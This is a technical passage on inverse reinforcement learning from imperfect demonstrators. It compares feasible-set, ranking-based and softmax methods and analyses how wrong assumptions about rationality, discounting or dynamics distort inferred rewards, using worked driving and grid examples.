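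Unless the scale of the rewards is fixed, the learner could shrink them until any advisor met the limits. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. They measure loss as a discounted average per step, which lies between 0 and 1. On this scale the satnav driver's three roads are worth 0.53, 0.47 and 0, and she loses 0.32 by taking the bad one so often. Any limit of 0.33 or more keeps her real values in the set.

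Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of her discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Her average reward is then $\sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and she respects her limit if

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d'(s,a)-d_k(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)\;\le\;\epsilon_k$$

for every $d'$ that some policy could produce. These inequalities are linear in the rewards, so standard linear-programming software can search the set. It doesn't have to go through every policy, because Kim and colleagues replace the long list with one extra variable per state and one inequality per state and action.

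### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose there are two roads home, worth 0.6 and 0.4, so the first is better by 0.2. A careful driver takes the first road on 80% of trips and loses an average of 0.04 per trip. A careless one takes it on 30% of trips and loses an average of 0.14. The learner doesn't know the values or the losses, but someone has told it that the careful driver loses at most 0.08 on average and the careless one at most 0.21.

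If the first road is better by $g$, the careful driver loses $0.2g$, so $g$ can't exceed 0.4. If the second road is better by $g$, she loses $0.8g$, so $g$ can't exceed 0.1. The same calculation for the careless driver gives the second row:

| Driver | Limit on her loss | How much better the first road can be |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.08 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Careless | 0.21 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Both | | −0.1 to 0.3 |

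The careful driver shows that the second road can't be much better, and the careless driver shows that the first road can't be much better either, because otherwise she would lose more than her limit. The range of possible gaps includes the true gap of 0.2, but also zero and small gaps in the wrong direction.

### When one demonstrator is perfect

A learner can infer more from an imperfect demonstrator if it also has a perfect one for comparison. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest example, the perfect demonstrator takes one action, and a second demonstrator takes a different one that earns at most 0.5 less. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the perfect demonstrator alone shows that the first action is better by between 0 and 1. The second demonstrator narrows this to between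 0 and 0.5, which removes a quarter of the pairs of rewards that were still possible.

An imperfect demonstrator who always acts as the perfect one does adds no information. The most informative imperfect demonstrator acts quite differently but does almost as well, which shows that the actions she prefers are nearly as good as the perfect demonstrator's.

Poiani and colleagues also show how to derive a limit without knowing the rewards. For example, if two drivers want the same things but one plans with a discount factor $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$, her loss (now in total discounted reward) is at most $2|\gamma-\gamma'|/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma'))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma' = 0.89$, the limit is 1.8 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma' = 0.8$, it is 10, so it rules nothing out. The learner also needs more data when there are extra demonstrators, especially if they take some actions only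 rarely.

### When nobody is perfect

Kim and colleagues do not assume a perfect demonstrator. They study how close the feasible set is to the set of rewards that make the truly best policy optimal. They measure the remaining error as the most this policy could lose under any reward function in the feasible set. All their guarantees assume that the declared limits are large enough for the feasible set to include the true rewards.

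Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of reward functions. The set is guaranteed to shrink (Theorem 3.5) if her limit is below $\alpha/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of her time that she spends outside them. For example, if earlier drivers covered 50 pairs, one reward function that fits them all gives 1/50 to each of those pairs and nothing to the rest. A new driver who spends 20% of her time elsewhere loses 0.2/50 = 0.004 under that function, so a limit below 0.004 rules it out. This requirement is very strict, partly because the rewards have to add up to 1. The exact condition is weaker, since the set shrinks if and only if some reward function in it would make the newcomer lose more than her limit.

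The error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy (Theorem 3.6). It is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the mixture's $d$ and the best policy's, plus the mixture's average limit. If the differences add up to 0.1 and the average limit is 0.02, the error is at most 0.12. With a single decision and one best action, a mixture is never closer to the best policy than its closest member, so the bound is small only if at least one demonstrator is close to the best policy.

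Theorem 3.7 doesn't need one. Suppose the truly best policy loses more than δ under some wrong reward function. The theorem requires that, under that reward function, this policy still beats some demonstrator by at least ε − δ, where ε is the limit on her loss. Her total loss is then more than δ + (ε − δ) = ε, so the learner discards the reward function. For instance, suppose δ is 0.1 and a driver's limit is 0.15. If the best policy loses 0.12 under some reward function and she loses 0.06 more, her total loss is 0.18 and the learner discards that reward function. If there are enough varied demonstrators to rule out every bad reward function this way, the error is at most δ, however poor each of them is. The limits also have to be nearly tight, since a driver with a very generous limit would hardly ever exceed it.

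Kim and colleagues describe this as a route to exact recovery, but exact recovery still needs a perfect demonstrator. Nobody loses anything under a flat reward function, one that is equal everywhere. If every limit is at least 0.1, a reward function that is 90% flat and 10% anything else, even the exact opposite of what people want, also passes, because nobody can lose more than 0.1 under it. Only smaller limits, not better coverage, can rule out such reward functions, and the error reaches zero only if someone's limit is zero.

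### Why common mistakes mislead a likelihood method

A method such as maximum-entropy IRL infers rewards that make the observed behaviour likely, so it has to assign a high value to frequent actions, even if most people take them by mistake.

If four more careless drivers join the two-road example and all six make the same number of trips, they take the first road on only 38% of trips. A softmax learner that assumes β = 1 for everyone then infers that the second road is better by 0.48. Estimating a separate β of at least 0 for each driver, as Beliaev and Pedarsani do in a richer model, doesn't help here. In the best fit, the second road is still better and the careful driver is the one choosing at random. The feasible set doesn't change, because the new drivers have the same behaviour and the same limit as the old careless driver. It still allows the second road to be better by at most 0.1.

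Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of error can persist even when their own bound is arbitrarily small (Proposition 3.9). In their softmax example, one good demonstrator almost always takes the better of two actions and has a tiny limit. The many bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have a limit of 1, which gives no information about them. If the good one is right 99% of the time and β is 1 for everyone, three bad ones are enough to make the softmax method give the worse action all the reward. The proof lets β depend on the declared limit, but β must stay above zero. A softmax learner that ignored anyone with a limit of 1 would avoid the problem.

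Their example against ranking methods has three actions. The learner is told that the best demonstrator and two middling ones, who nearly always take the second-best action, each did better than the worst demonstrator. The second-best action is on the winning side in two of these comparisons and the best action mainly in one, so the method gives all the reward to the second-best. The example is rather unfair to ranking, because the learner isn't told that the best demonstrator beat the middling ones. With those two comparisons added, the same method gives all the reward to the best action.

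### Experiments with shortcuts and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts to the goal. Simulated demonstrators walked sensibly but ignored any portal they didn't know about. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each knew a single portal. The table shows how much the truly best policy lost under the learned rewards, averaged over 20 maps:

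| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal. But the comparison favours the feasible set, because the maximum-entropy method used β = 1 throughout. These demonstrators were ignorant rather than erratic, so a fitted β might have done better. The limits were all 0.1, and the feasible set also contained much worse reward functions than the ones in the table. The good results therefore depend on how the learner chose from the set. It chose the reward function that gives the demonstrators' average behaviour the largest advantage over a *baseline* policy that the designer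 assumes is substantially worse.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that need one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. The researchers then measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. With maximum entropy, it did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

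The feasible-set method again had some help, because its baseline was a solution made up entirely of placeholders, which gave it an example of the exact mistake the demonstrators made. The maximum-entropy method had no such example and learned from data in which four out of five demonstrators wrote the placeholder wherever a given tool belonged.

### Ranking demonstrations instead

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to say how far either fell short. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such rankings in a method called T-REX. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a neural network to give higher total reward to higher-ranked attempts, then trains a second program to maximise that reward. Because the reward is based on what improves from the worst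 attempt to the best, the second program can continue that improvement and do better than the best attempt.

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, against a best demonstration of 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346 against 800 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. This success may have been partly luck, because the reward it learned for that game was a poor guide to scores above those in the demonstrations.

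T-REX can tolerate some errors in the rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from video, they got between 63% and 88% of pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A follow-up method, D-REX, doesn't need people to rank demonstrations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) train a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then add increasing random noise to its actions. They assume that noisier versions are worse, which is reasonable if the demonstrator is better than random. The assumption would be wrong for the satnav driver, because noise would improve her choices.

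They also prove that a learner will beat the demonstrator if her shortfall from the best policy is greater than the learner's own errors in the reward function and in the policy it learns from that function. A worse demonstrator makes this condition easier to meet. The result guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator, whereas Kim and colleagues want to recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal. Rankings also don't suit people who are equally good overall but good at different things, like the walkers who each know one portal.

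A reward function can get nearly all the rankings right and still lead to poor behaviour when maximised. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found rewards that predicted new comparisons accurately but produced poor policies, and that scored those policies above policies trained on the true reward. The learner had relied on features that merely tended to accompany good behaviour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reduces this problem by asking people for a reason with each comparison.

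### Who sets the limit?

The bounded approach replaces a model of mistakes with a number that someone has to supply. If the careless driver's limit in the two-road example were set to 0.1 instead of 0.21, the first road could be better by at most 0.14, and the learner would rule out the true gap of 0.2. The learner would not detect this error, because the flat reward function satisfies every limit, so the set of remaining reward functions is never empty, however wrong the limits are. Setting both limits to 1 would avoid the error, but the learner would then exclude nothing.

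When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned rewards perform on separate data. This works if the designer can judge performance independently. If the only evidence is more behaviour from the same people, the designer still has to guess how rational they are.

The learner also has to avoid flat and nearly flat reward functions. It can rule them out if it knows that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin, or that a demonstrator loses at least a certain amount. Poiani and colleagues show how to include this knowledge. Without it, the learner needs a rule for picking one reward function from the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the set's average.

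Kim and colleagues' rule, which favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline, can also fail when mistakes are common. With one careful driver, five careless ones and random choice as the baseline, it picks the wrong reward function, in which the second road is better by 0.1. Random choice is a bad baseline here because it does better than these drivers on average. A baseline of always taking the second road would give the right answer, but choosing it requires knowing which road is worse.

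Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that in the worst case a learner can't estimate the feasible set accurately without seeing what the demonstrator does in every state, which is a difficulty in large problems. They also object to the set's sharp cut-off. If a demonstrator who is assumed to be perfect chooses a muffin over cake, the set excludes both a reward function that gives muffins 0.99 and cake 1 and one that gives muffins 0 and cake 1, although the first is nearly right. They propose scoring each reward function by how much the demonstrator would lose under it. A learner can estimate this score for one proposed reward function at a time, and in some large problems the data it needs doesn't grow with the number of states. Someone must still decide how large a loss is acceptable before the learner can use the score to accept or reject a reward function.

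## What a wrong rationality level does to the inference

A learner that uses the softmax formula doesn't need a limit on the person's losses, but it does need a value for β. Researchers often set β to 1 or another fixed number without measuring it. This does little harm if the learner has plenty of data and only has to find the best action, but it can do a lot of harm if the learner has seen only a few choices, has to weigh the person's wishes against a downside of known size, or is learning from someone who is more careful in some situations than in others.

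### When a wrong β does no harm

Assuming the wrong constant β stretches or shrinks every inferred gap by the same factor, so the learner still ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove this for decisions with any number of steps, when the person is a soft maximiser with one positive β and the learner assumes another (Theorem 57). Their learner has unlimited data and looks for a reward function that, under its own model of behaviour, would produce exactly the behaviour it sees. The person's β may depend on what she wants, as long as it is the same in every state. The same result holds for maximum causal entropy (Theorem 59).

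Both theorems also show that if the person isn't a soft maximiser of the assumed kind for any constant β, the learner gets part of the ordering wrong for some reward functions.

A learner that only needs the optimal policies can tolerate a much less accurate model of the person. By Theorem 56, a learner that assumes softmax noise on single actions finds the optimal policies whenever the best actions in each state are exactly the ones the person takes most often, and she takes every action with some positive probability. For example, a driver might take the best road on 90% of trips and each of two worse roads on 5%, regardless of how bad each one is. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that the value of each worse road is log 18 ≈ 2.9 below that of the best road. This estimate is wrong if one of the worse roads is nearly as good as the best, but the learner still takes the right road. In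 problems with several steps, the learner picks action values that reproduce the person's choices and then works out rewards that fit those values. The action with the highest inferred value is therefore the one she takes most often.

The condition excludes some sensible people. The traveller who takes the direct train because she sometimes misses connections may usually avoid the route a perfect planner would take. A learner that assumes noise on single actions would infer that she prefers the direct train for its own sake. The requirement of positive probabilities matters less, because Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action they never see as unlikely rather than impossible.

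A learner that assumes perfect choice cannot tolerate any deviation from it (Theorem 58). If a perfect chooser uses every action that ties for best, each set of best actions corresponds to exactly one pattern of behaviour. When the person departs from that pattern, the learner either infers a different set or finds no set that explains the behaviour. Under the softmax model, many patterns, from nearly random to nearly perfect, correspond to the same policy ordering, so β can be wrong without changing the inferred ordering.

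| What the learner assumes | When it finds the optimal policies | When it finds the whole ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax noise on single actions | The best actions are the likeliest, and every action has positive probability | She is a soft maximiser with any constant β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | She fits this model with any constant β |
| Perfect choice | She chooses perfectly and uses every best action | Almost never, even if she chooses perfectly |

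This is a good reason to assume softmax choice rather than perfect choice, even if nobody knows the right β.

### How this compares with delegation

Kosoy's condition on the advisor in Delegative IRL and the condition in Theorem 56 both require a best action to be the person's most likely action, but Kosoy's also limits how often she takes bad actions. Suppose a driver takes roads worth 1, 0.9 and 0 on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips. She meets Theorem 56's condition. To be β-rational in Kosoy's sense with β = 2, she would have to take the worst road at most $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as often as the best one, or on about 5% of trips.

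In other respects Kosoy's condition is more lenient. The advisor may never take some actions, and if two roads tie for best she may prefer one out of habit. The conditions differ because Kosoy's learner lets the advisor act on its behalf, so it suffers the consequences if she enters a trap. Skalse and Abate's learner has already seen unlimited behaviour, so the person's mistakes don't harm it.

Under Kosoy's condition, overstating β is also more dangerous than understating it. The condition limits how often the advisor takes bad actions, so an advisor who meets it with β = 10 also meets it with β = 5. The theorem therefore still applies if the designer understates β, provided that the stated β grows fast enough with the horizon and the learner's hypotheses include the advisor's real behaviour. If the designer assumes β = 10, the advisor is expected to take an action that loses 1 at most once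 for every 22,000 times she takes her favourite, but if her β is really 5, she could take it as often as once for every 148 times.

### When the learner knows what something costs

A driver takes a quiet road on 73% of trips and a busy one on 27%. The log-odds are about 1, so if β is 1 per pound, the quiet road is worth £1 more to her. If β is 5 per pound, it is worth only 20p more. Now suppose the quiet road has a new 50p toll and the learner has to decide whether to pay it. The learner pays if it assumes β = 1 but not if it assumes β = 5.

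Theorem 57 doesn't help here because the toll stays at 50p whatever β the learner assumes. It would help if the learner had inferred the driver's dislike of tolls from her choices, using the same β, because both values would then be wrong by the same factor and the learner would make the right decision. A learner that is unsure of β should therefore try to observe the trade-off, for example by watching the driver choose between toll roads and free ones.

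It isn't safer in general to guess low or to guess high. The table shows how much the driver loses per trip with different tolls:

| Toll | β is really 5, learner assumes 1 | β is really 1, learner assumes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30p | Pays, loses 10p | Doesn't pay, loses 70p |
| 50p | Pays, loses 30p | Doesn't pay, loses 50p |
| 90p | Pays, loses 70p | Doesn't pay, loses 10p |

A wrong β causes the same problem when the learner has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

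### When β changes from one situation to another

Suppose a driver is alert in the morning, with β = 4, and chooses between two roads that differ in value by 0.25. In the evening she is tired, with β = 0.5, and chooses between two roads that differ by 2. In both cases β times the gap is 1, so she takes the better road 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1 for both trips, although the evening gap is eight times as large as the morning one.

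The learner still knows which road is better on each trip, as Theorem 56 guarantees. But it can go wrong if it has to give something up. If it can drive her only once a day, for example, it has no reason to choose the evening. If she took the better road on only 70% of evenings, the learner would infer an evening gap of 0.85, when the real gap would be 1.69. It would then drive her in the morning, gaining 0.25 instead of 1.69.

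No constant β can correct this, because changing β scales both inferred gaps equally and leaves their ratio the same. The error could easily be this large in practice, since Cundy and Filan's best-fitting model of Wikispeedia players had a β of 3.0 for routines and 0.4 for other clicks. If those estimates are right, a learner that used one β for both could misjudge the relative importance of two choices by a factor of 7.5.

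### When the size of the rewards is fixed too

A learner can compensate for a wrong β only if it can rescale the rewards. Many learners can't, because their designers fix the scale in advance or use a prior that favours a certain scale. The wrong β then distorts other parts of the inference.

Suppose three options are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The learner is given that the third is worth 0 and that the squares of the other two values add up to 1. A person with β = 5 picks the options 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 1, no allowed values fit these percentages exactly, and with unlimited data the best fit is 0.99, 0.15 and 0. Assuming β = 1 treats the person as more erratic than she is, so the learner can explain her strong preference for the first option only by giving that option a larger lead, which requires lowering the value of the second.

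The learner still picks the first option if it can. But if it has to choose between the second option and a coin toss between the first and third, it prefers the coin toss, even though the coin toss is really worth 0.4 and the second option 0.6. The opposite error does less damage in this example. If the person's β is 1 and the learner assumes 5, the best-fitting values for the three options are 0.72, 0.69 and 0.

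### When there are only a few choices

With little data, β also determines how much the learner should trust each choice. Suppose the learner knows that one of two options, A and B, is better by 1, but not which. If it assumes a rationality level of $\hat\beta$, each choice of A multiplies its odds in favour of A by

$$\frac{1/(1+e^{-\hat\beta})}{1/(1+e^{\hat\beta})} = e^{\hat\beta}$$

and each choice of B divides them by the same factor.

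Suppose A is better and the person's β is 1, so she picks A 73% of the time. In three choices, there is about an 18% chance that she picks B at least twice. If she does, a learner that assumes β = 5 will compute odds of at least 148 to 1 that B is better. With the right β, the odds would be 2.7 to 1 after two choices of B and one of A, and 20 to 1 after three choices of B.

Both learners favour the option she has picked more often, so the difference matters only if the learner's confidence affects what it does. Suppose it keeps asking until it is 99% sure and then acts:

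| Real β | Assumed β | Average number of questions | Chance of choosing the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.7 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.1 | Practically 0 |

This learner asks about four extra questions when it assumes too low a β. If it assumes too high a β, it stops after one answer and gets more than a quarter of its decisions wrong. It is too confident by then to ask for more answers, which would probably have corrected the mistake.

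Even the right β doesn't help much when the person barely prefers one option to the other. Someone who picks A 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but a learner would need about a million choices to be reasonably sure which of them it was watching. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for every continuous behavioural model, including softmax (Theorem 72). However small the error in the observed policy, the inferred reward function can be as wrong as possible. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, so they suggest that learners could rule such rewards out.

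### Experiments on guessing too high and too low

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested wrong values of β on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. Each reward function was a vector of length 1, with one number for each colour. The learner started with about 1,000 candidate reward functions and saw five pieces of feedback from a simulated person. These were demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a robot. The researchers compared a learner that always assumed β = 1 with one that fitted β to feedback about known rewards and one that was told the true β.

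When the person's real β was well below 1, the learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the other two. When the real β was above 1, it did about as well as the others. The researchers therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

A learner that assumes too high a rationality level $\hat\beta$ overreacts to mistakes. If the person makes a choice that is worse than her best option by $L$, the learner assigns that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta L}$ under her true reward function. For a loss of 1, this bound is 37% if $\hat\beta = 1$ and 0.7% if $\hat\beta = 5$, so a single mistake can lead the learner to almost rule out the true reward function.

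They also argue that assuming a low β does no harm when the person is perfectly rational, because the true reward function then always has the highest likelihood. The proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula, and the claim isn't true in general. Suppose a perfectly rational driver takes the best of three roads worth 1, 0.9 and 0. A learner that assumes β = 1 gives her choice a probability of 44% under the true values, but 58% if the roads are worth 1, 0 and 0. It would therefore favour the wrong values, although it would still take the right road.

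Similarly, underestimating β in the experiments increased the error in the inferred rewards but hardly affected how well the learner acted on them. The researchers attribute this to the fact that reward functions differing by a constant lead to the same behaviour. Another possible reason is that a less confident learner averages over more candidate reward functions, which brings its estimate closer to zero without necessarily changing which colours it prefers.

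A lower β can also protect a learner from errors that aren't random. In one test, the simulated people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the best moments of a path. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than random behaviour, the learner that assumed β = 1 had an average regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11, and a learner given both biases exactly scored 0.05. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two results are too close to separate. When the people were only short-sighted, assuming β = 0.5 instead of 1 also helped, and assuming β = 5 made the results worse. With a fitted β, the learner treats part of the bias as noise, so it relies less on the choices that the bias distorts.

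### Choosing what to ask

A learner that can choose its questions also needs β to decide which to ask. The same paper found that the learner learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when β was low, and more from demonstrations when β was high. This held even when β was the same for both types of feedback.

A demonstrator can choose from a huge number of paths, and a very erratic one may pick a path that reveals almost nothing about her preferences. In a comparison, the learner can offer her two paths that differ in exactly the way it needs to learn about. But if it hasn't yet learned which differences matter to her, it may offer two paths she likes equally, and a careful demonstrator's choice of path would have been more informative. The common advice to begin with demonstrations and use comparisons for fine-tuning therefore works badly when the demonstrator is very erratic.

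A wrong β can do harm both when the learner chooses questions and when it interprets the answers. In one simulation, the person's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values was especially important when choosing questions, because the learner otherwise underrated comparisons. In another simulation, the person's β was 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stopping the robot, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the best choice, but treated them as far more reliable than they were, so the right β mattered more when interpreting the answers.

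Fitting β also helped in the study with real people, who found comparisons much easier than demonstrations. It helped most when the learner chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for demonstrations alone). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the evidence is weaker than the smallest p-value suggests.

### Newer results

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong β affects a faster, approximate form of Bayesian IRL. They simulated demonstrators in grid worlds with four values of β, ranging from almost random behaviour to almost perfect. They trained the learner with each of the four values on each demonstrator, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They measured how closely the learner matched the probability that the demonstrator gave to the truly best action.

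With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a rationality level β below the advisor's real one. With more data, this advantage faded and using the right β mattered more. Overall, a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate.

It is surprising that a wrong β should beat the right one, because an exact Bayesian learner that has the right prior and makes the best use of its beliefs can't do better on average by assuming something false. The advantage of underestimating β therefore probably comes from the approximations in the method or from the measure of success, and it may not carry over to other algorithms. In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the β that produced the demonstrations, so those results don't show how well the method would work with a person whose β is unknown.

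Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical bound on the cost of a wrong β. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates, so that the rewards it infers will also be useful in other environments. They use the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which a wrong β multiplies the inferred rewards by the ratio of the real β to the assumed one. If the mismatch is small, it adds a loss of the order of

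$$C\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{real}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}}-1\right)^2$$

where $C$ depends on the rewards and the environments. Halving a small mismatch cuts this bound to a quarter, but collecting more demonstrations doesn't reduce it at all.

This is consistent with Theorem 59, under which a wrong β leaves the policy ordering intact, because Villin and colleagues measure success as reward plus a bonus for varied actions, and their learner also acts as a soft maximiser with the assumed β. If it assumes twice the real β, it infers rewards half as large, and the two errors cancel when it acts. It then behaves exactly as randomly as the expert, which is the wrong amount of randomness under that measure of success. A learner that took the best action according to the inferred rewards would lose nothing from the error in their scale.

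The bound also applies only to very small errors in β. With the settings of the paper's experiments, where β is 20 and each demonstration lasts 100 steps, the proof holds only for errors up to about 0.0005% at the largest rewards considered. A larger error may still do little harm, but the theorem doesn't bound that harm, and the experiments don't test it because they all use the right β.

### What would settle the matter

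These tests with simulated people show what happens with little data or fixed rewards, but they leave out two of the cases in which a wrong β could do the most harm: when the person's β varies between states, and when the learner's decisions involve outside costs.

An experiment with real people could cover both. Researchers could pay participants a known amount for each option, which would fix the true differences in value, and then estimate each person's β across many situations, both easy and hard, hurried and unhurried. If a person's β hardly varied, a single number would be enough to rank policies, but if it varied as much as the Wikispeedia estimates suggest, learners would need a separate β for each kind of situation.

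The participants could then choose between things they wanted for their own reasons. The learner would use these choices to predict how much each person would pay to get her preferred option, and the researchers would offer it to her at a random price. Her decision to buy or refuse would show whether the learner had judged the strength of her preference correctly and, if not, how much money it would have wasted on her behalf.

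## What other wrong assumptions do to the inference

A learner can get β wrong and still rank every policy correctly. But Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about how the world responds to her actions, can lead the learner to infer a reward function that ranks policies in almost the reverse of the right order. This is consistent with other researchers' findings that small errors do little harm under certain conditions.

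### A different discount rate

Skalse and Abate's example has three places and two routes from the first to the last. For instance, a driver can go straight home or stop at a shop first. Stopping immediately reduces her reward by 1 and makes no difference later, so she usually goes straight home. Her discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose we add 900 to the reward for driving to the shop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for driving home from it. She discounts the second change to 900, so the two cancel. This is potential shaping, so a learner can't tell the new reward function from the old one however long it watches her.

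If the learner settles on the new reward function but plans with a discount factor of 0.89, it discounts the 1,000 to 890. Stopping at the shop then seems worth 9 instead of −1, so the learner always stops there. With a discount factor of 0.8999, the learner would make the same mistake only if the amounts were more than ten times as large. However close the two discount factors are, some reward function is extreme enough to cause the mistake.

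Theorem 54 covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect choice, softmax choice and maximum causal entropy, in any environment where some action affects where the person goes next. Theorem 55 measures the damage with a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Whatever the person does, the reward functions that explain her behaviour can be up to 1 apart once the discount factor changes.

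### Different dynamics

For dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a walker on a slippery grid. When she steps right, she is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. The rewards in the table are one choice that fits their description:

| Movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
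| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both functions, a step to the right on the slippery floor earns 1 on average, a step to the left earns −1, and a step up or down earns 0, so the walker behaves the same way under both. On a dry floor she never moves diagonally, so she goes right under the first function and left under the second.

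The floors don't have to differ this much. If she slips on only 2% of steps, the second function works as before once the diagonal rewards are 99 and −99. Theorems 52 and 53 state the general result, which holds even if the dynamics differ in just one state.

A learner can rule out this example by assuming that reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the person ends up. That helps only if her real rewards have this form, and potential shaping can still cause errors. Suppose a river road always leads to a bridge in summer. If γ is 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for taking the river road and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving the bridge has no net effect, because the later loss of 10 is discounted to 9. In winter, the police divert half the traffic before the bridge, so the expected discounted loss is only 4.5. A learner that inferred these rewards in summer therefore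 overrates the river road by 4.5 in winter.

### When the learner starts from the wrong assumption

In these examples the learner modelled the person correctly but went wrong when it used the result elsewhere. It can also assume the wrong discount factor or dynamics while inferring her rewards. Theorems 62 and 63 show that none of the three standard models can then guarantee even the right optimal policies. This happens with discounting because, if the person's discount factor differs from the learner's, any discount factor we use to judge the result differs from at least one of them, and with shaped rewards that difference can lead to the wrong optimal policies.

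Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help, because any error, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5 on the distance scale (Theorems 73 and 74). This is worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy.

Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which errors a softmax learner can tolerate. For any ε below 0.5, the learner is guaranteed to infer a reward function within ε of the person's real one if and only if she always acts exactly as the softmax model predicts for some reward function within ε of her own (Corollary 66). Someone who slightly overrates one road meets this condition, but someone whose discount factor differs from the one the learner assumes generally doesn't.

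They had also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences when rewards are close to zero. Theorem 84 shows that requiring every reward function to have a certain overall size doesn't solve this, because a learner can reach that size by adding a large amount of potential shaping to a tiny preference for either road. The learner would have to measure size after removing the shaping, which amounts to assuming that the person isn't nearly indifferent.

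### People who discount hyperbolically

No single discount factor describes a person who discounts hyperbolically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. Someone who divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$ values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. At the next step, exercising counts for the full −16 and the benefit for only 15, so she goes home.

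She is a naive planner. A sophisticated planner would never join, and a *resolute* planner, who keeps to her original plan, would join and exercise.

Suppose a learner knows exactly how the naive planner discounts, but wants to advise her using a steady discount factor of 0.9. The plan is then worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so she should join and exercise. But her behaviour also fits a reward function in which joining earns 14, exercising costs 46, and going home after joining costs 30, because every comparison she makes under hyperbolic discounting comes out the same. With this reward function and the steady discount factor, the plan is worth −3.1, and she should never join.

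Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any reward function in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps (Theorem 9). The exception is when the steady discount factor gives the next step the same weight as the person does. They leave open what happens if the learner assumes the wrong discount function.

### Options the person did not have

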